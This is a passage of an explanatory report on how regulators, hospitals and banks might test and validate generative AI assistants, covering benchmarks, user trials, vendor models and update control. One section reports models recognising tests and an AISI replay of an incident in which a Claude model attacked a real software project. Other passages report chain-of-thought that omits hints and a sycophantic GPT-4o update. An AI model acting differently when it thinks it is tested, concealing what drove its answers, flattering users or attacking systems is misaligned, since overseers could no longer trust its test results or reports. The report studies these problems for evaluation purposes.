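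| Clinical proficiency | Communication | The same advice for a patient who reads poorly |
| Generalisability | Robustness and repeatability | One message in ten wordings, run several times each |
| Generalisability | Performance across subgroups | Messages in different dialects and from different age groups |
| Agentic conduct | Planning, tool errors and human checkpoints | Whether the assistant waits for approval before it cancels an appointment |

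The seller would choose elements to suit the assistant's intended use and risk, and would need the last element only if the assistant can act on its own. An assistant fails on scope if it refuses ordinary questions or if it gives in when a user pleads.

Ten pass marks are harder to meet than one. Suppose the assistant truly meets all ten standards, and each test is large enough to give it a 95% chance of passing. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is

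0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

A good product would fail at least one of the ten tests 40% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing all ten, the seller would need about a 99.5% chance of passing each one, which requires much larger samples. Averaging the ten scores would avoid this problem, but a high score for kind tone could then offset missed heart attacks.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA uses "benchmarks" mainly to mean published, reusable tests, although a seller could also write tests for its own device. Innolitics welcomes the idea of a shared test because reviewers could compare scores across products. However, published questions tend to end up in training data. The FDA also lists saturation among the problems of public benchmarks, meaning that nearly every product scores close to the maximum, so the test no longer distinguishes good products from adequate ones.

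Independent organisations could keep test sets secret. The FDA points to two of its programmes as possible templates, one that accredits testing laboratories and one that approves tools for evaluating devices. Secrecy would protect the scores but make it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the questions.

### The five forms of clinical confirmation

A product can pass every benchmark and still fail with real users, so the FDA describes five ways to check it under more realistic conditions. The table lists them in the agency's order, from least to most rigorous.

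| Form | With the hospital assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | It drafts replies to last year's messages | What nurses would have done with the drafts |
| Shadow deployment | It drafts replies to today's messages, but nobody caring for the patients sees them | The same |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors write to it as patients | How common each kind of message is |
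| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its work on real cases, with or without knowing who wrote what | What happened to the patients, unless someone follows them up |
| Prospective study | Nurses use it on new messages under a plan fixed in advance, perhaps with random assignment | Whether other hospitals would get the same result |

The seller might not need a prospective study. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA has asked how companies should choose and justify a method of confirmation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants examples of when shadow deployment would be sufficient. This request is reasonable because shadow deployment is inexpensive and doesn't expose patients to the product.

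A form higher on the list does not always replace a lower one. Actors can show how the assistant handles vague answers, but because the seller decides what the actors complain of, only real patients' messages, old or current, can show how often patients write about chest pain.

Logs are also of limited use for testing chatbots that talk to patients directly, because they don't record how a patient would have answered a different question. If a nurse asked a patient last year whether the pain spread to her arm, but the chatbot would have asked about breathlessness, there is no record of what she would have told the chatbot. Shadow deployment has the same limit because the patient never sees the chatbot's question. To test anything after the opening message, the seller needs actors, simulated patients or a live study.

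The FDA also asks whether to compare a device with the care patients would get without it, which might be a clinician's unaided judgement, a late review by a specialist, or nothing. Without an automatic reply, a patient who writes at two in the morning may not hear from a nurse until the next afternoon, so an assistant slightly less accurate than the nurse could still help the patient. A drawback of this comparison is that a product can pass more easily at a hospital with worse staffing.

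Companies may collect some data from real use before authorisation. MedTech Dive describes a programme in which they do this while exempt from premarket requirements. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### How far the comparison with doctors holds

An exam is useful when its scores support conclusions about things it did not test, and there is some evidence that certification exams for doctors do this. Gray and colleagues (2024, *JAMA*) studied 6,898 recently trained hospital doctors in the US. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores had an 8% lower seven-day death rate than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training showed no such association. The study cannot prove that the knowledge tested in the exam caused the lower death rate.

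A trainee doctor who handles one case well may handle the next one badly. Medical educators call this case specificity, and it is why clinical exams use many short cases instead of one long one.

Language models' abilities are also correlated to some extent. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on the others. This supports using a general exam to choose between models, but gives weaker support for relying on a particular model's untested abilities.

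A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose that across many models the exam score has a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy on drug doses, and that dosing accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. For a model two standard deviations above average on the exam,

expected dosing accuracy = 80 + 0.8 × 2 × 5 = 88%

remaining standard deviation = 5 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 3 points

If accuracy is roughly normally distributed, about one in six such models would get fewer than 85% of doses right. The hospital can infer from the exam that this model is probably better than most, but if it needs to know the model's dosing accuracy, it still has to test it.

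A model's pattern of strengths may also differ from a person's. An examiner who has seen a trainee recognise every stroke and every case of meningitis would reasonably expect her to recognise a severe asthma attack. In the study described earlier, ChatGPT Health made no mistakes on textbook emergencies but repeatedly underestimated a severe asthma attack.

In its comments to the FDA, the Chamber of Commerce objects to claims of general "competency" for this kind of reason. It wants companies to evaluate defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate, and to state where the product works reliably and where it doesn't. The Chamber represents device makers, but the evidence supports its position here. Its proposal is also close to the FDA's, since a seller who picks elements for the intended use and tests each one properly would do most of what the Chamber asks.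 They mainly disagree about whether good results on the tested elements should count as evidence about an untested one.

The comparison also raises a legal problem. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* (2026) reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion between regulators. In the US, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so both could claim authority over software that does a doctor's work.

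### Whether a test measures what its name says

Each of the ten elements names an ability, but a test named after that ability may measure something else. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test of "recognising emergencies" that uses only textbook cases of stroke may mostly measure whether a model remembers textbooks. A multiple-choice test of medical knowledge partly measures skill at eliminating options.

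*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) drew on 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Many of the benchmarks set out to measure something broad, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear or agreed definition of it. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers often could not tell a real difference from chance. The Oxford Internet Institute, which led the review, gave the example of reading too much into a model's high score on medical exam questions, when passing exams is a small part of what doctors do.

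The review covered research benchmarks, and a company preparing an FDA submission would have to be more careful about statistics. The problem of definition would remain. The seller of the hospital assistant can check a test of emergency recognition in several ways:

- Doctors can compare the test cases with a year of urgent messages and look for kinds of emergency that are missing.
- The seller can check that the score does not change with things that should not matter, like the length of the draft.
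- It can run two or three versions of the product through both the test and a shadow deployment. If the version with the best test score misses more real emergencies than the others, the test is a poor guide.

The last check is the most informative, but it also takes the longest. With only 200 urgent messages a month, the seller may need many months to tell two good versions apart.

### Trials with real users

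Bean also led a University of Oxford trial that shows how much worse a model can perform when people use it than when it is tested alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name conditions that might be responsible and decide what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which used whatever source they would normally use at home. They also gave the same situations directly to the models.

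| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often left out details the models needed, and they did not always pick the right answer from the several possibilities the models mentioned. These losses multiply, so if a chatbot mentions a relevant condition in 70% of conversations and the user names it in half of those, only 35% end with the right answer.

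The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results did not reliably predict how real people would do. This matters for the FDA's proposal because the agency is considering a role for virtual patient avatars in testing, as Wilson Sonsini reports. Avatars make it possible to run thousands of conversations cheaply, but a seller should first compare them with real patients in a smaller number of conversations.

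All three chatbots date from 2024. A newer one may ask better questions, which would help fill in the missing details. Only another trial with people can show whether they then act on its answers correctly.

Doctors may also gain little from using a model, even though they describe cases better than patients do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 US doctors and let half of them use GPT-4 along with their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with prompts written by the researchers, scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not have it. A benchmark of the model alone would therefore have poorly predicted how well doctors did with it.

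A study at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had a better result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 patient visits and compared clinicians who had a tool built on GPT-4o with clinicians who did not. The tool read the record at set points during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at the red ones. Independent doctors who reviewed a random sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

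OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The study also did not show that patients recovered better with the tool. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

When Penda introduced the tool, its managers also coached clinicians and tracked who ignored red signals. The share of visits that ended with a red signal unresolved fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others, for whom the software ran silently. A hospital that bought the same software but skipped the coaching might not see the same reduction in errors.

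### Why results differ between users and settings

The Oxford volunteers had to describe the problem themselves, while the Penda tool read a record that a clinician had written. The volunteers also had to know when to ask. The Penda tool checked every visit and interrupted only when it found a problem, so a clinician who felt sure of a wrong diagnosis still got the warning.

A tool's benefit also depends on how often clinicians make errors without it. If they make diagnostic errors in 30% of visits, a 16% reduction prevents about five errors per 100 visits. If they make errors in 5% of visits, the same reduction prevents fewer than one, and the harm from false warnings may outweigh the benefit. A result from a busy clinic with few specialists may therefore not carry over to a teaching hospital, even if the software performs identically in both.

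Results also depend on how users react when the model is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with a model's recommendations. The group that saw sound recommendations scored about 85%, while the group that saw errors planted in three of the six cases scored about 73%. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, but this evidently did not protect them. A nurse working through the hospital assistant's drafts is in a similar position, with less time per case.

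A trial can show that a model improves one outcome without showing whether it improves others. Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centres. Patients who talked to a chatbot before seeing the specialist had consultations 28.7% shorter than those who did not. This is strong evidence that the chatbot saves specialists' time, but a hospital that wants to reduce missed diagnoses would need a trial that measures them.

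Such a trial can be large. Suppose nurses send unsafe replies to 4% of messages, and the seller believes that the assistant will reduce this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, it needs about

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 5,300

replies in each group. That assumes every reply is independent. If the hospital assigns whole nurses to one group or the other, replies by the same nurse resemble each other, and the formula for repeated runs of the same case applies. With 100 replies per nurse and a correlation of only 0.01, the seller needs nearly twice as many replies, from about 105 nurses in each group.

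Assigning individual messages at random takes far fewer nurses. But a nurse who sees the assistant's drafts in the morning may write better or lazier replies without it in the afternoon, which makes the comparison less reliable. Most hospitals could not run either version for long enough on their own, so several would have to take part.

The bank has an easier job because it can check the figures in a memo against the accounts. It could randomly assign 200 loan applications so that officers write half the memos with the assistant and half without. Reviewers who don't know which memos used the assistant could then count material errors in the signed versions, since the credit committee will read those rather than the software's drafts.

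### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Nobody had to check this for a sepsis score, which applies the same formula to real and test records. A language model can detect signs that it is being tested, such as an unusually tidy case description or an invented company name, and its output may change as a result.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently in the two settings, though it does not necessarily do so.

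The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem when it investigated a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario and published the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often stated that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test, or both.

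The possible effect on an error rate is easy to calculate. Suppose the model behind the hospital assistant recognises 60% of test messages as tests and is more careful with them, so that 1% of those drafts are unsafe compared with 5% of the rest. The test would show

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 5% = 2.6%

If real messages never look like tests, the rate in use would be 5%, almost double the rate in testing. A message that reads like an exam question may lead to a more thorough answer, so this difference could arise without the model hiding anything.

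The effect may well be small for drafting replies to patients, and a seller can check for it. Shadow deployment helps because the messages are real and arrive in the usual way. The seller can also run the same 500 real messages in both the live format and the benchmark format, then compare the error rates. Agents that browse websites or use tools are harder to test this way, because a simulated environment contains many small signs that it is artificial, and running the agent in a real one can do damage.

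### Setting the pass mark

Lenz objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation renamed. The objection seems right, though not very damaging. In device engineering, verification shows that a product meets its written requirements, and validation shows that it meets users' needs. Lenz considers the confirmation methods reasonable and notes their use with other kinds of device. The new names could cause confusion in a product with several functions, because engineers might have to record tests of the generative part in one set of terms and all other tests in another.

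The lack of advice on writing those requirements, which Lenz also criticises, is a bigger problem. If a test of emergency recognition has no pass mark, the seller can't tell whether the score is good enough.

A seller can work one out by starting from the harm and going backwards. The hospital receives 2,400 urgent messages a year. Suppose it is prepared to accept one unsafe reply to an urgent message a year, and that nurses fail to notice a fifth of unsafe drafts. The assistant may then produce unsafe drafts for at most

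1 / (2,400 × 0.2) ≈ 0.21%

of urgent messages. To show this with 95% confidence, the seller needs about 1,440 urgent messages without an unsafe draft, or seven months' worth. If nurses fail to notice half of the unsafe drafts, the limit drops to 0.08%, and the seller needs about 3,600 messages, or a year and a half's worth.

The limit of one a year is a judgement and can't be derived from a test. The hospital could base it on its nurses' current record, if it has one. The nurses' own miss rate can be measured, but only in a test that includes nurses. Developers may be best placed to run the benchmarks, as provider groups argue, but the miss rate depends on how many drafts each nurse has to check and how long she has for each, and the hospital decides both.

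## Reviewing the design of a model built by someone else

Even if the hospital assistant gets 1,440 urgent messages right, the hospital still knows little about kinds of message that weren't in the test. Bank validators have the same problem, so besides testing a model, they review its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. A model that works for good reasons is more likely to keep working on cases outside the test, but a validator can judge those reasons only if she can see the design.

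### What a validator asks about a scorecard

Suppose the bank's scorecard has ten variables, including income, debt and whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. The validator asks why each variable is there, whether the law allows it and whether its points make sense. Developers often set the scale so that every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment:

score = constant + (20 / ln 2) × ln(odds of repayment)

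On this scale, a missed payment that lowers the score by 40 points cuts the odds of repayment to a quarter of what they were. An applicant with a 2% chance of default would have about a 7.5% chance after missing a payment. The validator can ask an experienced lender whether that sounds right, and then compare the figure with past loans.

A bank has no repayment data on applicants it turned down. If it rejected 40% of applicants in 2022, the developer built the credit scorecard on the other 60%, and the validator checks how the developer allowed for the missing data. She also questions assumptions, such as counting a loan as a default once it is 90 days late, and tests alternative models. If a scorecard with five of the original ten variables separates good borrowers from bad almost as well, the developer has to justify the other five.

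### The same questions for the memo assistant

Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a bank can know a traditional model's inputs, calculations and outputs when it adds the model to its inventory. A language model agent's calculation also depends on the documents the agent retrieves, the tools it calls and the software that coordinates them.

The seller of the memo assistant wrote part of the design and can show it to the bank. The validator can read the standing instructions, check the randomness setting and see how the software picks passages from the borrower's file. Suppose a file runs to 300 pages of about 600 tokens each, or 180,000 tokens, and the foundation model accepts 128,000. Then 29% of the file has to be left out, and the validator should find out how the software chooses what to leave out. If the software finds the passage about a broken loan condition in 90% of files, and the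 model reports it correctly in 95% of those, about one memo in seven will miss or misreport it.

No theory explains why training a foundation model on a huge collection of text should produce sound credit analysis. The seller may know only what the AI developer has published about that text, and the FDA wrote in 2024 that even developers of such models typically cannot know everything in their datasets.

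Bhattacharyya and colleagues have published a detailed method for reviewing generative models in banks. They present it as their own view, so it is not evidence of what Wells Fargo does. They keep the structure of the 2011 guidance and divide conceptual soundness into six reviews. The table applies these reviews to the memo assistant.

| Review | What the validator can do | What she still won't know |
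|---|---|---|
| Literature and choice of model | Read research on the foundation model and the seller's reasons for choosing it | Whether the research applies to credit memos |
| Data quality | Check that the test files resemble the bank's borrowers and that experts marked them consistently | What the foundation model learned from |
| Specification | Review instructions, settings and the limit on input length | How the AI developer trained the model |
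| Explainability | Trace each fact in a memo to its source | Why the model recommends lending |
| Fairness | Compare memos on similar borrowers from different groups | Which biases the tests did not bring out |
| Benchmarking | Compare the assistant with other models and with simpler software | Whether they all make the same mistake |

The last review includes asking whether the bank needs a generative model at all, a step banks could easily skip. A simpler program could copy the most important sentences from the borrower's documents without writing anything new. If the credit committee finds those extracts nearly as useful as the generative model's output, the bank can avoid most of the difficulties in the table.

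Much of what the middle column lists is a form of testing. A validator who compares memos on similar borrowers is studying what the assistant does, because she can't study how it works. The Wells Fargo researchers consider it much harder to explain a generative model's overall behaviour than a single output, and suggest that testers may have to profile its behaviour instead. Their paper describes methods and lists chatbots that summarise outside research for credit memos among its examples of bank applications, but it doesn't report a completed validation. Banks seldom publish validation reports, so outsiders can't tell how many use similar methods.

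### Whether interpretability can replace theory

For non-generative models, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead of a review of theory. A bank may well want to use the same alternatives for the memo assistant.

The Shapley value is a common interpretability measure for narrow models. It estimates how much a variable contributed to a score by averaging the change in the score when that variable is added to every possible combination of the others. Ten variables have 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. If each word in a borrower's 2,000-word letter counts as a variable, there are 2^2,000, or about 10^602. Software can work from a sample of these, but the validator must first choose a number to explain, such as the probability that the memo recommends lending. The result is a list of influential words. If "supermarket"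 is on the list, she still can't tell whether the model took into account the risk of depending on one customer.

Researchers who can see inside a model can explain more of its behavior. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model and asked which other symptom to check. The model named visual disturbances. They found internal activity corresponding to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication the question had not mentioned, and suppressing this activity changed the answer. This is close to the kind of explanation a validator wants. However, the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts took hours of work. It also requires the model's weights (the numbers set during training), which the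 bank doesn't have.

The bank could get the weights by choosing a model that anyone can download. It would also control the version, but developers of such models often don't release the training data.

Asking the assistant to explain its recommendation takes much less work, but the explanation may leave out factors that influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, but a validator still cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is complete.

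### Whether comparison with other models can

Comparing two models works for scorecards because borrowers eventually repay or default, which shows which model was better. With credit memos, the validator often has only the two models' outputs to compare, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors, as did larger and more accurate models from different developers.

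This limits what the bank can learn from a second model. Suppose the memo assistant gets 5% of important facts wrong, and the second model also gets half of those wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the comparison misses

0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

of the assistant's errors. If the second model instead failed independently on 5% of facts and agreed with the assistant's wrong answer a third of the time, the comparison would miss fewer than 2%.

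Comparison is a good way to choose between products and to find memos that deserve a closer look. It can't show that the design is sound, and current interpretability methods can't show this for a document as long as a credit memo. The bank has to rely mainly on tests of the finished product and accept that it will know less about untested cases than it would with a scorecard.

### Effective challenge without access to the model

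The Federal Reserve wrote in its 2011 letter that effective challenge, the independent criticism that bank supervisors expect, depends on incentives, competence and influence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes effective challenge as an adversarial process rather than a review of documents, and as worthless if any of the three is missing.

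The bank can arrange for its reviewers to be independent and to have the right expertise. A reviewer who reports to the team that bought the assistant has little reason to look for faults, so she should report to someone else. The bank probably needs both a credit expert, who may not know how language models fail, and a machine learning specialist, who may not notice a misreading of the accounts in a memo.

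A reviewer can find a flaw in a model without access to its weights. Suppose she suspects that the assistant gives too much weight to borrowers' confidence. She takes 200 past files and writes two versions of each borrower's covering letter, one confident and one plain, with the same facts. The recommendation differs in 22 pairs. In 18 of these, only the confident letter leads to a recommendation to lend, and in the other four, only the plain letter does. Some pairs would differ anyway because the model's output varies, but those differences should favor each version equally often. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time.

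The test worked because she thought of tone. With the scorecard, she could see at once that tone was not one of the ten variables.

Influence is harder for the reviewer to secure. The bank can tell its officers to leave out covering letters, and the seller can instruct the model to ignore them. If neither works, only the AI developer can retrain the model, and it is unlikely to do so for one bank. The reviewer can still restrict the assistant or stop the bank from using it, but this power matters only if the bank's managers are willing to give up a product that their loan officers like.

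### Who is responsible for bought-in models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to apply the same principles to vendor models as to their own. Vendors were supposed to provide test results and evidence about a model's design and intended use. If a bank could not see the code, it could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. *Validating Vendor Models*, by RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates such models, also stresses the 2011 guidance's advice to keep knowledge of the model inside the bank in case the vendor closes or stops supporting it.

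The vendor section of SR 26-2 is shorter than the one it replaced, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the new expectations "streamlined". The agencies no longer list what a vendor should hand over, but they still call it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's "conceptual soundness, design, development data, and performance". A bank can do this for a scorecard it buys, because the vendor can describe the loans it used without naming the borrowers. The seller of the memo assistant has never seen the development data, so it can't describe them.

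Because SR 26-2 doesn't cover the memo assistant, the bank has to look to more general rules on suppliers. In the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, the agencies warn that using outside firms can reduce a bank's direct control and add risk, which they expect the bank to manage. They mainly have in mind a contract between two parties, but here the AI developer is the seller's supplier, and the bank may have no contract with it. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), bank trade groups ask how far banks must supervise such firms directly, and want supervisors to consider how much bargaining power banks actually have. The trade groups have a fair point, though a bank that can't get enough information can also decline to buy.

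The FDA holds medical device manufacturers responsible for the safety and effectiveness of the whole device, including any off-the-shelf software, which the manufacturer buys and doesn't control. For higher-risk devices, the agency also recommends that the manufacturer obtain assurance about the supplier's development methods, for example through an audit.

This rule developed around components like operating systems and databases. A database stores the dose that a doctor entered, and a manufacturer can check that the same number comes back. The foundation model behind the hospital assistant writes the advice itself. The seller is responsible for that advice, so it has a strong reason to ask the AI developer for information, but the rule gives the seller no power to obtain any. A small company is also unlikely to persuade a large AI developer to accept an audit.

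### Ways of getting information from the AI developer

There are at least three routes by which information about a foundation model could reach the people who review products built on it.

| Route | Who sees the information | What it covers | Duty to provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA master file (under discussion) | FDA staff | Architecture, origin of training data, known failures, health benchmark results, update commitments | None |
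| System card | Everyone | The developer's own tests of ability and safety | Largely voluntary |
| EU AI Act documentation | Companies that build on the model | Intended tasks, architecture, input limits, type and origin of training data | Legal duty |

The FDA already lets suppliers submit confidential information in a master file, which a device manufacturer can refer to with the supplier's permission. In its 2026 discussion paper, the agency asks whether AI developers could do the same for foundation models. According to Hall Render, the file might include results for patient subgroups, safety guardrails and the availability of audit logs. It would not clear the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective.

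Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the idea is like a filing by a maker of gel capsules. The maker may want to keep its ingredients secret, but the FDA has to know them to assess a drug that uses the capsule. The comparison explains the procedure well but makes the file sound more informative than it would be. A chemist can predict a good deal about a capsule from its ingredients, but nobody can work out from a model's architecture and sources how often it will miss a heart attack.

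The benchmark results and known failures would be more useful to an FDA reviewer, who could ask whether the seller had tested for those failures. But the seller wouldn't see the file. If the file recorded that the model confuses two similar drug names, the seller might learn this only when the FDA asked about it, after the seller had designed and run its tests. The hospital wouldn't learn it at all. AI developers could solve this by giving sellers a shorter version that lists the failures and leaves out the trade secrets.

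*System cards.* Many AI developers publish a system card, also called a model card, with a major release, describing the tests they ran and the faults they found. A validator can use it to identify faults to test for. If the card reports that the model tends to agree with the user, she can test whether the memo assistant recommends a loan more often when the officer sounds keen to approve it. But the developer chose the tests and ran them without the seller's instructions or the bank's documents. A card may also cover cyberattacks and biological weapons at length without addressing how well the model reads financial accounts.

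Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general purpose models to give companies that intend to build on them documentation that helps them understand what the model can and can't do. It has applied to new models since August 2025. The documentation must cover the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated them, which is the information the seller lacks. But developers may still protect trade secrets, so the seller might get no more detail than "public web pages and licensed text". The minimum requirements don't include test results. A seller that deals only with American hospitals can't demand the documents under European law, although it may benefit if the developer gives all its customers the same package.

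### Who has a reason to disclose

Innolitics reports that the FDA refers to AI developers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file worthwhile. Developers have several reasons not to disclose. Details of training data could help competitors and could become evidence in copyright cases. A list of known failures could help attackers or support a patient's lawsuit. Confidential filing addresses some of these concerns, but medical devices are also a small part of the business for a company that sells a general chatbot to millions of people.

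A developer that specialises in medical models has much more to gain, because nearly all its customers need regulatory approval. Innolitics argues that publishing summaries of training data could become a selling point, because the summaries help customers get devices cleared. Innolitics advises such customers, so it would benefit too, but its reasoning is sound. A single file could also save a developer from answering the same questions for fifty manufacturers.

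Sellers want information from the AI developer but may not want to tell a hospital that a competitor could build much the same product on the same model. The hospital has the most influence before it signs the contract. Hall Render advises organisations that depend on outside foundation models to review their contractual rights to transparency and audits. A hospital could reasonably ask for the name and version of the model, the seller's results for urgent messages, and any faults the AI developer has reported to the seller.

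### When many products share one model

Suppose a bank runs five products on the same foundation model, and each has a serious fault in 1% of months. If the faults are independent, all five will fail in the same month about once in ten billion months. If half of each product's faults come from the foundation model, all five will fail together in about 0.5% of months, or once in 17 years. A validator who reviews each product separately will see a 1% failure rate in both cases.

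The same thing can happen across banks. A borrower whom one bank misjudges can normally try another, but this doesn't help if every bank makes the same mistake. Suppose five banks use memo assistants that each wrongly recommend turning down 10% of sound borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, only one sound borrower in 100,000 gets a wrong recommendation from all five. If the assistants share a foundation model and always make the same mistakes, one in ten does.

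These are extreme cases, and products with different instructions and documents will not always fail together. Using models from several developers should help, but the study by Kim, Garg and colleagues suggests that their errors will still be correlated.

American bank supervisors' advice in SR 26-2 on risks that several models share doesn't extend to generative AI, and the OCC avoids implying in its examiner framework that banks must add up their AI risk. A bank can still do so by recording the foundation model and version behind each product in its inventory, then running a common set of questions through every product. If three products misread the same set of accounts, their owners can look for a shared cause.

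A hospital may find it hard even to list which of its devices use foundation models. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* found FDA summaries too generic for a reader to tell. One example is the summary for DeepHealth's Saige-Dx, which reads mammograms. DeepHealth has announced a partnership to build on a foundation model from another firm, HOPPR, but a reader can't tell from the summary whether Saige-Dx uses it.

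Master files could help the FDA track which devices depend on the same model, even if the files' contents were less useful than hoped. Each manufacturer would need the AI developer's permission to refer to a file, so the agency would have a record of the devices that used that model. If one device started giving dangerous advice, the FDA would know which other manufacturers to contact. It would still miss every device whose AI developer had chosen not to file.

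## Controlling updates and monitoring after release

The hospital's test results for both the sepsis score and the assistant apply only to the versions it tested. The sepsis score changes only when someone installs a new version, but the assistant has more parts, and several companies can change them without asking the hospital.

### What counts as a version

According to Crowell, the FDA's 2026 discussion paper notes that a generative device can change through its prompts, document retrieval, guardrails and user interface as well as its model. The table gives examples for the hospital assistant and adds its users as another source of change.

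| Part | Example of a change | Who makes it | How the hospital might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A new model runs under the old name | AI developer | It might not |
| System prompt | "Keep replies under 100 words" | Seller | The seller tells it |
| Retrieved documents | A revised drug leaflet | Publisher or hospital pharmacy | The pharmacy knows, but may not think of the assistant |
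| Tools | The appointment system writes dates in a new format | Hospital IT department | Wrong bookings |
| Filters | A stricter block on messages about overdoses | Seller or AI developer | Missing drafts |
| Users' habits | Nurses stop opening the patient's record before they sign | Nurses | Less time spent on each draft |

Even a change that seems stylistic, such as a 100-word limit, could remove the question about breathlessness from a reply about chest pain. The seller should therefore record the exact combination of model, prompt, documents, tools and filters behind each test result. The hospital has to measure nurses' habits separately, because they can't be given a version number.

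Retesting every combination takes a lot of expert time. If five software parts each change four times a year on different dates, the hospital gets 20 versions a year. The seller can reuse saved messages, but experts would still have to mark the new replies. At five minutes per draft, marking replies to 1,440 urgent messages would take 120 hours. Doing this for 20 versions would take 2,400 hours a year, which is more than a full-time job. Grouping the changes into four releases a year would cut the work to 480 hours.

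### When the AI developer changes the model

The seller can group only the changes it controls. The FDA noted in 2024 that device makers may lack "control of and visibility into" the data behind a foundation model. Device makers may also not notice when the model changes.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at identifying whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was worse at following requests to reason step by step. A hospital product that relied on the model's step-by-step reasoning could have seen a similar change in its results.

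An AI developer's own tests can also miss a fault. OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to agree with users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt something was slightly off. A hospital assistant with this fault might agree with a patient that her chest pain was only indigestion.

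AI developers often let customers pin a version, which means requesting a dated release instead of the newest one. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate pinning and advance notice of changes. Pinning only delays the switch to a new model, because developers eventually retire old releases. With 60 days' notice, the seller can rerun its saved messages on the new model, but it probably can't complete a study with nurses.

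According to Covington, the FDA is also asking how manufacturers could use contracts and technical controls to detect vendor updates. One inexpensive control is to send the model the same 50 questions every night, with random sampling turned off, and compare the answers word for word. The vendor's hardware can cause small differences, but if 40 answers change on the same night, the manufacturer should ask why. Regulators may learn of such changes only from the companies. Kayla Cristales, an attorney with Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates."

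### Changes approved in advance

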